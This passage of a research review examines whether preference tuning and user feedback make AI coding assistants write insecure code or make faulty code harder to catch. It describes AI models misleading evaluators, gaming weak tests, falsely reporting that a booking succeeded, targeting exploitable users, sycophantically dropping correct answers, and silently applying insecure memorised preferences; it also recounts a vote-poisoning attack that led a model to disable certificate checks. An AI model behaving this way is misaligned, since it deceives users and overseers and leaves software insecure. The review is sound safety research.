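| Mistral 7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | +7.6 |

Security improved in all six models, although the training examples did not focus on it. The base models wrote insecure code in 33% to 45% of cases, so much of the problem existed before anyone trained the models to be helpful. These models are small and old, so these percentages probably don't apply to current assistants.

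The models learned to reproduce example answers through supervised training. Nobody voted on their output, and He and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work. People's preferences may still have had some influence on the last three models in the table, because their examples came from conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models, which had probably been through preference tuning.

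*Hidden in the Comments* (2026) examined a narrower question and also found little difference between base and instruction-tuned models. When comments in a program contained insecure content, base models followed it 86.5% of the time and instruction-tuned models 84.5%.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found that supervised training on secure code raised the share of secure output from 70–75% to 84–90%. Further training with DPO added little and sometimes made the code less secure. The DPO pairs recorded which code was secure rather than which code developers liked, so the study did not test tuning on user preferences.

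### Votes that turned off certificate checks

An experiment with the `verify=False` setting shows that votes alone can make a model write less secure code. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether one ordinary user, who can only type prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, could change a model for everyone. In their scenario, the user gets the model to produce sometimes a secure answer and sometimes an insecure one, then votes for the insecure one. The model writes both answers, so the user needs no special access to the training data.

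The researchers simulated 200 of these skewed examples and mixed them with 1,800 examples from a public dataset, which represented other users' feedback. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on all 2,000. The training method, KTO, learns from separate likes and dislikes, so it doesn't need pairs of answers.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the model for scripts that fetch data from sensitive services, such as a cryptocurrency exchange. It turned off the certificate check in 60% of its solutions. When it had to pick between a secure and an insecure version, it picked the insecure one 53% of the time. Both figures are rates after training, not increases. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a company that tested only general ability would have missed the problem.

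Skewed feedback influenced the model's code more easily than its factual answers. The same amount of feedback did not make the model repeat invented facts or false news when it answered open questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it has already learned is easier than teaching it something new. Ordinary preference tuning would also reinforce common weaknesses more easily for this reason, since the training data of a model trained on a lot of public code probably contains many examples of `verify=False`.

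The number of skewed examples also mattered more than their share of the data. In a multiple-choice test on false financial news, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time without skewed feedback and 73% of the time with 100 skewed examples among 10,000 others. The researchers think the other feedback couldn't cancel the skewed examples because it was about unrelated things.

Ordinary developers would not all vote the same way. Suppose that 54% of votes on a certificate error favour the weak fix, 46% favour the secure one, and opposing votes cancel out. Every 100 votes would then give the weak fix a net 8, so it would take 2,500 votes to match the 200 in the experiment. A popular assistant might well collect that many on a common error, though opposing votes may not cancel out exactly in real training.

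The code result also comes from one training method and one kind of weakness. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DPO, they used invented facts instead of code, and the effect on multiple-choice answers was much smaller.

### Where models learn to agree

Users may unintentionally make a model worse by rewarding it for agreeing with them. The best-known evidence is a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found that assistants trained on human feedback often agreed with users' views, endorsed weak arguments and dropped correct answers when users objected, and that human preference data can reward this behaviour.

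Newer evidence suggests that the reward for agreeing with the user is fairly weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI answers, using a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user. In one collection, HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

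People often favoured agreement most when the user was right, in which case agreeing is helpful. But when Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, people favoured agreeable answers by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answers to such claims.

Training could still amplify a weak preference for agreement. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, compared with 54% in the earlier worked example. The comparison is loose because the agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways.

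A company can introduce the same pressure without collecting any votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on grades from another model. When the grading instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, the trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values that were likely to have this effect. Among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

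Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families to find out when sycophancy appears (*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*). On multiple-choice questions, they measured how far a remark such as "I think the answer is B" moved each model towards B. Such remarks already influenced every base model, and a professor's opinion had more influence than that of someone described as unreliable. Later training often strengthened these effects but did not create them.

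Giving in to the user during a conversation had a different origin. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of their least firm correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. If the user named a different answer, the released models switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases.

This habit was present after supervised training, before DPO. DPO reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, but in OLMo 2 it kept growing through DPO and the final stage. Preference-based training can therefore make a model more or less likely to give in, depending on the data and the rest of the training. DPO pairs don't have to record human choices, so these results may not carry over to training on users' votes.

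In the Requests example, a developer who starts by calling the certificate check a nuisance could influence even a base model's answer. If the assistant first offers the secure fix, then switches to `verify=False` when the developer objects that the fix is too complicated, the change would look more like the behavior that later training adds. The parallel is imperfect because the study used questions with one right answer. A developer who asks to turn the check off is giving an instruction, which the assistant can follow while still correctly identifying the risk.

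In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic, and it linked the problem to its use of user feedback. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's account as an example of the risks of learning from such feedback. The complaints were about how the model talked to people, so the episode is not direct evidence of a change in the code the model wrote.

### How coding assistants go along with users

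A coding agent can please its user by changing code that needs no change. Jiang and colleagues tested five models in Codex and Claude Code by having a simulated developer ask them ten times in a row to refactor a program (improve its structure without changing what it does). The developer never said what to improve. The programs were 50 short, clean algorithms and ten pieces of highly graded student coursework.

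The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. Most of the quality improvement came in the first turn. On the short algorithms, the models changed an average of 8 to 31 times the original amount of code before they first stopped. Some also edited the code in turns where they wrote that no change was needed. On the coursework, Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 71.7% of such turns.

These agents were doing what the user asked, and someone who asks ten times presumably wants something to change. The researchers did not measure security, and each extra edit could either introduce a weakness or remove one. They attribute the behaviour to preference training based on other people's research and did not compare tuned models with untuned ones.

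Assistants can also learn a user's preferences without training. Products such as ChatGPT store notes about a user and use them in later sessions. In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) told four assistants to remember that the user preferred a particular insecure method "for ease of debugging", then opened new sessions and asked for code where that method might apply.

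The average vulnerability rate in Python rose from 59.5% to 73.3% for ChatGPT and from 62.7% to 74.0% for Gemini. Across all four assistants and five languages, the increase ranged from 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points. The new kinds of weakness in Python mostly involved encryption and security settings such as certificate checks.

The assistants rarely mentioned that a stored preference had influenced them. ChatGPT did so in 2.3% of its answers and Gemini in 10.3%. They also warned users less often than when the same preference was in the prompt:

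| Where the insecure preference was | ChatGPT: vulnerable code | ChatGPT: warnings with vulnerable code | Gemini: vulnerable code | Gemini: warnings with vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 53.0% | 22.0% | 55.0% | 13.9% |
| Stored in memory | 64.0% | 27.6% | 70.3% | 15.2% |
| In the user's prompt | 61.3% | 67.4% | 62.0% | 57.5% |

If an assistant's memory stores a note that a developer turned off a check for one afternoon of debugging, the assistant could apply the same setting weeks later, usually without a warning. The note affects only that user and leaves the model unchanged, but the result would look like an effect of preference tuning because the assistant moves towards something the user once liked. A study of preference tuning in real products would therefore have to switch memory off, or at least keep it the same in both groups.

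Chen and colleagues also suggest that safety training may be one reason assistants normally handle encryption and certificates fairly well. If so, some training on human preferences has lowered w, although the researchers did not test this.

Agents also pick up weaknesses from existing code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects. In each task, an agent had to fill in missing code. They made two versions of every project, one where similar code elsewhere was secure and one where it lacked a safeguard, such as an input size check.

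All five models wrote secure code less often in the insecure projects, by 25 to 49 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%. The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a new web application next to existing ones that they didn't need to read. The share of new applications that were both correct and secure fell by an average of 3.4 points when the existing applications were insecure and rose by 4.4 when they were secure.

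The researchers then asked three of the agents whether the vulnerable C and C++ code they had just written contained any bugs. The agents identified the defect in at least 64.2% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 75.8%. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, the agents pointed to similar insecure code in the project at least 75% of the time.

So the agents could often recognise defects they had introduced. This doesn't show that they noticed the defects while writing, because the review came later and the question prompted them to look for bugs. Without such a question, they seldom warned the user. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the problem in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three models never did.

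Preference tuning might contribute to this copying if developers reward code that matches the rest of their project. But base models learn by continuing the text in front of them, which also encourages copying. Sun and colleagues did not test base models. However, the similar rates for base and instruction-tuned models in *Hidden in the Comments* suggest that models don't need later training to follow insecure material in their surroundings.

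### Other explanations for weak code

Models may write insecure code because they learned from insecure code. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) trained a model only on code without detectable vulnerabilities. It produced fewer security issues than the comparison model, and its code was about as correct. He and colleagues also found a high rate of insecure code from the base models they tested. Together, these results are good evidence that training code explains much of the rate at which models write insecure code, but they don't show whether preference tuning then raises or lowers that rate.

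Another possibility is that models can write secure code but don't because nobody asks them to. The evidence is mixed. In *Broken by Default* (2026), explicit security instructions lowered the average vulnerability rate of five older models only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B got slightly worse. Sun and colleagues tested newer agents, which responded better. A one-sentence reminder about security raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure solutions in the insecure C and C++ projects from 42% to 68%.

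When a reminder helps, the model evidently had the skill but didn't use it by default, as happened with Copilot and protocol versions in the trial by Mousavi and colleagues. Researchers would have to measure the effect of a reminder at each stage of training to find out whether preference tuning or supervised training encourages that default.

The effects of rewarding a model for passing tests are harder to distinguish from those of preference tuning because both could cause the same mistakes. For example, if the test server uses a certificate that the Requests library doesn't recognise, a reward for passing tests could favour `verify=False`, and so could a developer who judges the script by running it.

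Comparing successive models gives a rough idea of the combined effect of these influences. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) found that models that were better at coding suggested insecure code more often. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) found higher vulnerability rates in code from GPT-4o than in code from its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but warned that the makers had also changed the training data and instruction tuning.

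The newest and largest of these comparisons, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It tested 32 models from seven families on 119 tasks and ran attacks against the resulting code. In every family, the newest models produced more code that was both working and secure than the oldest models did. But every family still produced some working code that was not secure, and some of the newest commercial models did worse than their predecessors on certain memory and integer errors.

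These results don't rule out that preference tuning or rewards for passing tests make code less secure, because other improvements could hide the effect, as in the trials of older and newer assistants.

Extra training of any kind might also affect security. *SoK* (2025) reports that further training on non-code data increased vulnerabilities by an average of 27.3% in Llama models and 9.5% in Qwen models, even when the code still worked. This seems to conflict with the results of He and colleagues, whose general-purpose models became slightly more secure after training on chat conversations. The content of the data probably matters, since toxic text reduced security further. A drop in security after preference tuning could therefore come from the extra training itself rather than from user preferences.

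The table shows how far the main studies can separate preference tuning from these other explanations.

| Study | What differed between conditions | Can it isolate preference tuning's effect on code? |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Supervised instruction tuning | No, it had no preference stage |
| Hillel and colleagues | Skewed votes in the training data | Yes, but only for deliberately skewed feedback |
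| Yao and colleagues | Training stage, including DPO | No, it tested multiple-choice answers |
| Jiang and colleagues | The model and the program | No, it compared only finished models |
| Chen and colleagues | A preference stored in memory | No, the models stayed the same |
| Sun and colleagues | Security of the surrounding code | No, the models stayed the same |
| Xia and Alalfi | Vulnerabilities in the training code | No, but it supports a rival explanation |
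| Santos de Moura and colleagues | The model's family, version and size | No, many parts of training changed together |

A better test would be fairly cheap because the versions of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 from before and after DPO, which Yao and colleagues used, are public. Researchers could give those versions the coding tasks that Santos de Moura and colleagues used and compare the security of the code that works. They could also repeat the DPO stage with shuffled labels, as in the ideal experiment described earlier. To learn about coding assistants, they would also need to train a version on votes from software developers.

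## Whether tuning makes faulty code harder to reject

Preference tuning could leave w unchanged and still raise a_w, by making the weaknesses in a model's code harder to notice. The closest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who trained a model to satisfy a quick check and found that people then approved more of its wrong programs. Critics have since questioned their training method. The faults in those programs were also ordinary bugs, not security weaknesses.

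### A reward for passing two easy tests

Wen and colleagues first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model, to imitate correct solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of difficult programming puzzles. Each puzzle has a written description and a set of tests, 34 on average, and a program counts as correct only if it passes them all. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems to produce the tuned version.

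The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they based a substitute on how people checked code in a pilot study. Those evaluators mostly ran a program on a few simple inputs, writing 2.4 tests on average. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed a puzzle's two easiest tests, the ones that the starting model's programs passed most often. This reward agreed with people's verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49).

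Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs that the two versions wrote for 250 problems. The researchers had hired 20 people and dropped those who cheated or worked carelessly in a practice round. The students could run a program on their own tests. They then stated how confident they were that it was correct, and any confidence above 50% counted as approval. They earned $9 for a right verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one, which gave them a reason to check carefully.

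After the training, evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, and their error rate rose by almost the same amount, from 31.3% to 45.7%. Because the share of correct programs barely changed, this means that almost all the additional approvals went to wrong programs. The false positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. If "wrong" stands in for "weak", a_w rose by about 60% while a_s hardly moved.

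Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on the tuned version's programs. The average increase across evaluators was barely significant (p = 0.049), though a simpler test that counts only how many evaluators got worse would give a p-value of about 0.02. The programming result is more uncertain because it depends on a single tuned model, and another training run might have produced different behavior.

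Evaluators spent slightly longer on the tuned version's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. They did keep some doubts, since most of the increase in wrongly approved programs came from verdicts given with 75% confidence, not 100%.

### How the wrong programs got through

Evaluators usually wrote three to five tests. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first one, while the tuned model's could pass them all. On one puzzle, the tuned model's program passed only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's, yet only the tuned model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests. The tuned model had never seen those tests in training, so it had learned to handle simple inputs in general.

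The tuned model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. In the same case, the starting model put the faulty logic in a separate function called `check`, where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The tuned model used nested loops and conditions instead. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied more on their tests, which these programs often passed.

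The tuned model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Removing such a mistake is an improvement if the program then works, but if another fault remains, the evaluator has lost the clue that would have led to a closer look.

The model was not rewarded for writing readable code or handling difficult inputs, so it could get worse at both during training without intending to deceive anyone. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect incorrect programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on this one.

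### When the reward checks everything

Wen and colleagues also trained a version that was rewarded only if its program passed every test. Evaluators judged its answers to 160 of the 250 problems. More of its programs were correct, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the two-test reward. Evaluators also became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct. So whether reinforcement learning makes wrong code more convincing depends largely on what the reward checks.

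*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a related failure. When the researchers added training problems whose tests let some wrong programs pass, the model's accuracy suddenly dropped partway through training. They suspect it had learned to ignore unusual inputs. They measured only accuracy and didn't ask people to judge the programs.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on school mathematics problems. Rewarding only the correct final answer made the models' solutions accurate but harder for people with limited time to judge. One likely reason is that this reward ignored the working, which people had to read, whereas in programming the tests run the same code that the evaluator reads.

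Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model to write wrong solutions that a smaller model would accept as right. As it improved, people also became worse at spotting its errors. Unlike Wen and colleagues, Kirchner's team trained for this deliberately, but their result supports the idea that a model that learns to get wrong answers past a weak checker can also get them past people.

Even a reward for passing every test would help with security only if some tests failed on insecure code, such as a script with `verify=False`.

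### Faults in the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (blog track of the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference) that bugs in the training code may explain much of Wen and colleagues' result. They also consider the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit, whereas Wen and colleagues had presented it as standard practice that misled people by accident.

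Most of Chandna and colleagues' evidence concerns the paper's other experiment, in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Evaluators' false positive rate rose by about 24 percentage points in that experiment. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The answering model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

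The critics then repeated part of this experiment with the full stories, a newer model and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

This replication covered only one of the two reward models used for question answering. When the critics went back to the cut-off stories but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The change of model or instructions must therefore explain part of the improvement, so the critics go too far in attributing the original problem "entirely" to the missing information. The replication also had no human evaluators, so it is unknown whether people would have found its model's remaining wrong answers more convincing.

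The critics inspected the set-up for programming but did not repeat the training. The set-up cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which affected about a third of the problems (about 35% in the critics' summary and "roughly 30%" in their main text). The model's programs had the same limit. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit on programs may have encouraged dense code that people found harder to read.

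This could explain some of the loss of readability, but probably not the whole result. As far as the paper describes, the version rewarded for full correctness differed only in its reward, so it would have had the same limits, yet it misled people much less. The limits could still have made the effect of the two-test reward larger, because a model that has read only part of a problem will have trouble solving it fully but may still be able to write code that handles the easiest inputs.

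According to the critics, Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges also work without all the facts. The critics counter that the paper never mentions the limits, which suggests they were bugs.

The objection about missing information is weaker for security. A reward model without the story can't tell right answers from wrong ones, much as a developer who doesn't recognise a weakness can't tell secure code from vulnerable code. A company can give the reward model the story, but developers seem to miss weaknesses commonly in ordinary development, judging by the study in which they rated most pairs of secure and vulnerable code as equally secure.

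### What the critics concede about user feedback

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. They write that this has already happened in real products because of training on users' reactions. Their doubts are about standard RLHF with paid raters, which they consider importantly different. Their concession applies to coding assistants trained on accepted suggestions and kept edits, since both come from users.

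An earlier study of this risk, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), trained a small chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from simulated users. In one scenario, the booking tool failed when the assistant tried to book a trip. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly if the assistant mentioned it. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

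A coding assistant could learn something similar if developers react badly to warnings. Suppose one answer adds `verify=False` and explains the danger, while another adds it without comment. If the second gets fewer complaints, training on those reactions would teach the assistant to leave the warning out. The code would be the same, so w would not change, but developers would have less reason to reject it. Williams and colleagues didn't test coding, and they designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable. Their experiment therefore shows that such behaviour can develop, but not how common it would be.

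They also found that a model could learn to mislead only some users. In a scenario modelled on therapy, 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, and the model learned to recognise those users and behave normally with everyone else. If a coding assistant changed in a similar way, an average over all its users could hide it.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports, for answers that were not about code, that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together. After RLHF, the share of a model's answers that received the top rating rose sharply to more than 80%. In one of the benchmarks, the model also made more unverified claims and did more "paltering" (misleading people with true statements).

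### From functional bugs to security weaknesses

Wen and colleagues rewarded their programming model for passing two automatic tests, which stood in for a quick human check, and no person rated a program during the training. The result may therefore reflect the effect of rewarding a model for passing weak tests, which isn't preference tuning, as much as the effect of learning from people.

Mittal and colleagues found that people valued clear, explicit code when choosing between completions or edits. Training on these real preferences might make programs easier to read and their faults easier to find, the opposite of what happened in this experiment. But if developers accept any code that runs, training on their choices would reward almost the same thing as the two easy tests.

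The result for bugs in these programs may also not hold for security weaknesses. Training turned obvious failures into hidden ones, but many security weaknesses are already hard to see without it. Tuning can raise a_w only by hiding weaknesses that developers would otherwise catch. If developers already miss most weaknesses, the effect could be smaller than it was for bugs.

In the earlier invented example, 30% of suggestions were weak, and developers accepted 40% of weak and sound suggestions alike. If a_w rose from 40% to about 65%, the same proportional increase as in the evaluators' false positive rate, the weak share of accepted code would rise from 30% to about 41%. No study has measured such an increase for security weaknesses.

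The model's ability also matters. The starting version that Chandna and colleagues tested solved only about 35% of the problems. A model that can't find the right answer can often still earn a reward with one that looks right. Current models are much better at such puzzles, so they depend less on convincing wrong answers to earn rewards. This doesn't necessarily carry over to security, because a developer who can't see a weakness gives secure and insecure code the same reward.

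The evaluators were probably more alert than most developers, because they knew that the program might be wrong and earned more for judging it correctly. Developers know their own projects better but may not be looking for faults. Users of coding agents have to judge actions as well as code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 201 developers about this.

In the 2026 paper, 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code often approved at least one type of action without close review.

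### Agreeable and confident assistants

Other experiments have changed how an assistant talks or explains itself, without tuning the model. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, each with a different chatbot. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a hidden note about the student's mistaken ideas. One was instructed to go along with those ideas, while the other, without that instruction, tended to correct them.

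Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average with the corrective chatbot, compared with 5% with the agreeable one. They relied on unhelpful advice for about 47% of their working time with the agreeable chatbot and 3% with the corrective one. Yet 17 of the 24 students didn't notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable.

A company that trained on those ratings would have had little reason to favour the chatbot that helped students more, although students did sense they had made less progress with the agreeable one. Bo and colleagues studied beginners and used instructions to make the chatbot agreeable, so preference tuning might produce a much weaker effect. They also didn't look at security.

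Programmers can also be confident about faulty code when the assistant hasn't been made agreeable. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, short checks that a model had written to test a function's output. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct checks but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in their judgments of both. Experience made no clear difference.

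People took an average of 123 seconds to catch an incorrect check and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. Comments explaining the checks didn't improve accuracy overall. When a comment left out part of what the check required, people were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% with no comment. That drop could be due to chance, but their confidence clearly rose, from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. A comment such as "fetch the records securely from the server" above a line containing `verify=False` might reassure a developer in the same way.

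*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people, not involving coding, in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A model that learns to explain itself more consistently could therefore give people less warning that an answer is wrong.

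*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports that 34 participants trusted an AI reviewer more when it explained more, but rejected its recommendations more often with the fullest explanations than with moderate ones. People can evidently trust a reviewer more and still accept fewer of its recommendations. The experiment didn't test whether explanations helped people catch wrong recommendations.

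### The missing direct trial

Searches of research preprints found no trial that randomly assigned developers to tuned and untuned versions of the same model and measured how much insecure code they accepted. Companies may have data from A/B tests of their assistants that could answer the question, but the published accounts from Cursor and GitHub described earlier don't report security results.

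The closest trial found is *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Its 243 participants, mostly students, worked on short programming tasks either without AI or with one of seven models. The researchers assigned people at random, except for a GPT-4o group that they added later. Three groups got inline completion, mostly from base models, while the other AI groups used chat versions. Because training and interface changed together, a difference between these groups could come from either.

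Participants accepted 11.3% of the completions and copied code from 35.8% of the chat replies, though these rates aren't directly comparable. Mozannar and colleagues didn't separate secure suggestions from insecure ones, but they found that acceptance was a poor guide to usefulness. People accepted 15% of completions from GPT-3.5 and only 5% from the larger Code Llama model, although the two model families saved roughly similar amounts of time per task.

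| Experiment | What differed | Did it measure acceptance of faulty work? | Did it cover security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, programming | The same model before and after training on two easy tests | Yes, as approval by evaluators | No |
| Bo and colleagues | Instructions to agree with the user | Yes, as reliance on unhelpful advice | No |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Correctness of the checks and quality of the comments | Yes, as approval by programmers | No |
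| Mozannar and colleagues | Model, training and interface together | No, only acceptance overall | No |

A direct trial wouldn't need to be very large to detect an effect like the one Wen and colleagues reported. If developers accepted 30% of the untuned version's weak suggestions and 48% of the tuned version's, about 110 weak suggestions per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An effect half that size would take about 420 per version. Both numbers would need to be higher in practice, because one developer's decisions tend to resemble each other. Researchers would also have to compare similar weak suggestions from the two versions, as in the ideal experiment described earlier.

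## Warnings, instructions and review tools

Developers often misjudge the security of code even when the assistant has had no preference tuning, so measures that help them could be worthwhile whatever a direct trial of such tuning would find. A company can tell developers to consider security, warn them about particular suggestions, give them tools to check code, change the assistant's standing instructions, or reward secure work. None of the experiments on these measures compared a preference-tuned model with an untuned one.

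The experiments also measured different outcomes. A warning beside `verify=False` might lower a developer's stated trust in the assistant, help them notice the missing certificate check, or lead them to submit code that checks certificates. Only the last outcome makes the software safer, and the first two can occur without it.

### An instruction to store passwords securely

A website should store each password as a hash, a value computed from the password that is hard to turn back into it, so that a thief who steals the data can't simply read the passwords. A good password hash is slow to compute, which limits how many guesses the thief can test. It also mixes in a random value called a salt, so that two people with the same password get different hashes. Registration works without these protections, so a developer who only runs the program won't notice that they are missing.

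In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) ran two studies in which participants had to write the registration code for a website. They randomly assigned participants to receive no extra instruction, an instruction to use an AI tool, an instruction to store the password securely, or both instructions. All participants could use AI. The researchers scored each solution's security from 0 to 7, where 6 meets the industry standard.

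The first study took place in a laboratory in 2023 with 21 computer science students. Only eight got registration to work, so the scores are weak evidence about the instructions, but the screen recordings show how students handled security advice. One student, who had no security instruction, asked ChatGPT about validating passwords. ChatGPT made several suggestions, and the student adopted all of them except BCrypt, a secure hashing method.

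Another student did have the security instruction and received a secure BCrypt example, but couldn't import the library. The student told ChatGPT that adding libraries was impossible, got a simpler, unsalted hash, and submitted code using it that scored 2. As in the Requests example, the secure version caused an error and the weaker one ran. Training ChatGPT on the student's choice would have rewarded the weaker answer.

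The students' stated trust in AI tools often didn't match their behaviour. Fourteen of the 21 students said they didn't trust the tools' security suggestions, yet only two students checked every piece of code before using it.

The second study, in 2024, had 80 freelance developers in four groups of 20. If a developer's first submission left passwords readable, the researchers asked them to revise it.

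| Instruction | Average first score | First submissions that met the industry standard | First submissions with readable passwords | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 5.2 |
| Use an AI tool | 0.3 | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 3.4 |
| Store the password securely | 4.0 | 10 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 4.6 |
| Both | 3.3 | 9 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3.9 |

Both groups with a security instruction scored significantly higher at first than the group with no instruction (p = 0.006 and p = 0.048 after correction for multiple comparisons). This is strong evidence because the researchers assigned the instruction at random and scored the code that people submitted.

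Many of the others could write secure code when asked. The request came after they had finished, much as a reviewer might send a change back. Of the 41 people who had left passwords readable, 35 revised their code, and 19 then met the industry standard.

The six who refused to revise were wrong about their own code. Even after a general request for security, three of them were confident that the password was "encrypted", when the program had only converted it to Base64, which anyone can decode.

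Developers also overestimated how they would have behaved without the instruction. Of the 40 people who received it, 31 said they would have stored the password securely anyway. In the two groups without it, only six of 40 submitted code that hashed the password at all. Random assignment should have made the groups similar, so most of the 31 were probably wrong.

The security instruction could lead developers to ask the assistant for secure code, which lowers w, or to reject more of the weak code it offers, which lowers a_w. The scores combine the two effects. Among people told both to use AI and to consider security, those who used AI scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.014). But people chose for themselves whether to use it, and those who ignored that instruction may have paid little attention to the security instruction too. Four of the 13 who used AI still submitted a fast hash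 without a salt.

The instruction also specified exactly what to protect. In the trial by Jost and colleagues, a general request to pay attention to security did little to prevent cross-site request forgery, so an employer probably has to know about a weakness to prevent it.

### Warnings about a particular suggestion

A warning can reach the developer while the weak code is still on the screen. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, tested interventions with 76 freelance developers who had to store passwords. In three of the four conditions, the developers used an imitation of ChatGPT that the researchers had manipulated to suggest MD5, an outdated hash that lets attackers test password guesses very quickly.

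The researchers examined three kinds of help: prompts to consider security, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and password guidelines. The guidelines came from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and NIST, the US standards agency. This help made developers more aware of security, but 32% of those who were told that the assistant's recommendation was insecure still accepted a weak solution. They mistakenly considered it secure and were often confident in their choice.

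This design measures a_w almost directly, because the researchers planted the weak suggestion. The benefit of a warning depends on how many people would have accepted the suggestion without one. If 80% would have accepted it, a drop to 32% would mean that the warning prevented 60% of acceptances. If only 40% would have, the warning would have prevented 20% of them.

The people who accepted the weak code after a warning believed it was secure, so they apparently weren't trading security for convenience. They might have needed an explanation of how an attack on MD5 works, or a secure replacement that ran immediately, which is what the student who couldn't import BCrypt needed.

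An assistant can also warn users itself. The preliminary study *Do LLMs consider security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) suggested that ChatGPT could give unprompted security advice suited to the developer's situation. But assistants often don't give such advice, as Sun and colleagues found with coding agents.

Preference tuning could make such warnings even rarer if users react badly to them. A separate tool with fixed rules would keep giving the same warnings however users reacted, although users could turn it off.

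### Scanners, AI critics and highlighted code

A static analysis tool can check each suggestion as it appears and flag settings such as `verify=False`. These alerts are less useful when more of them are false, and the share of false alerts changes as the assistant improves.

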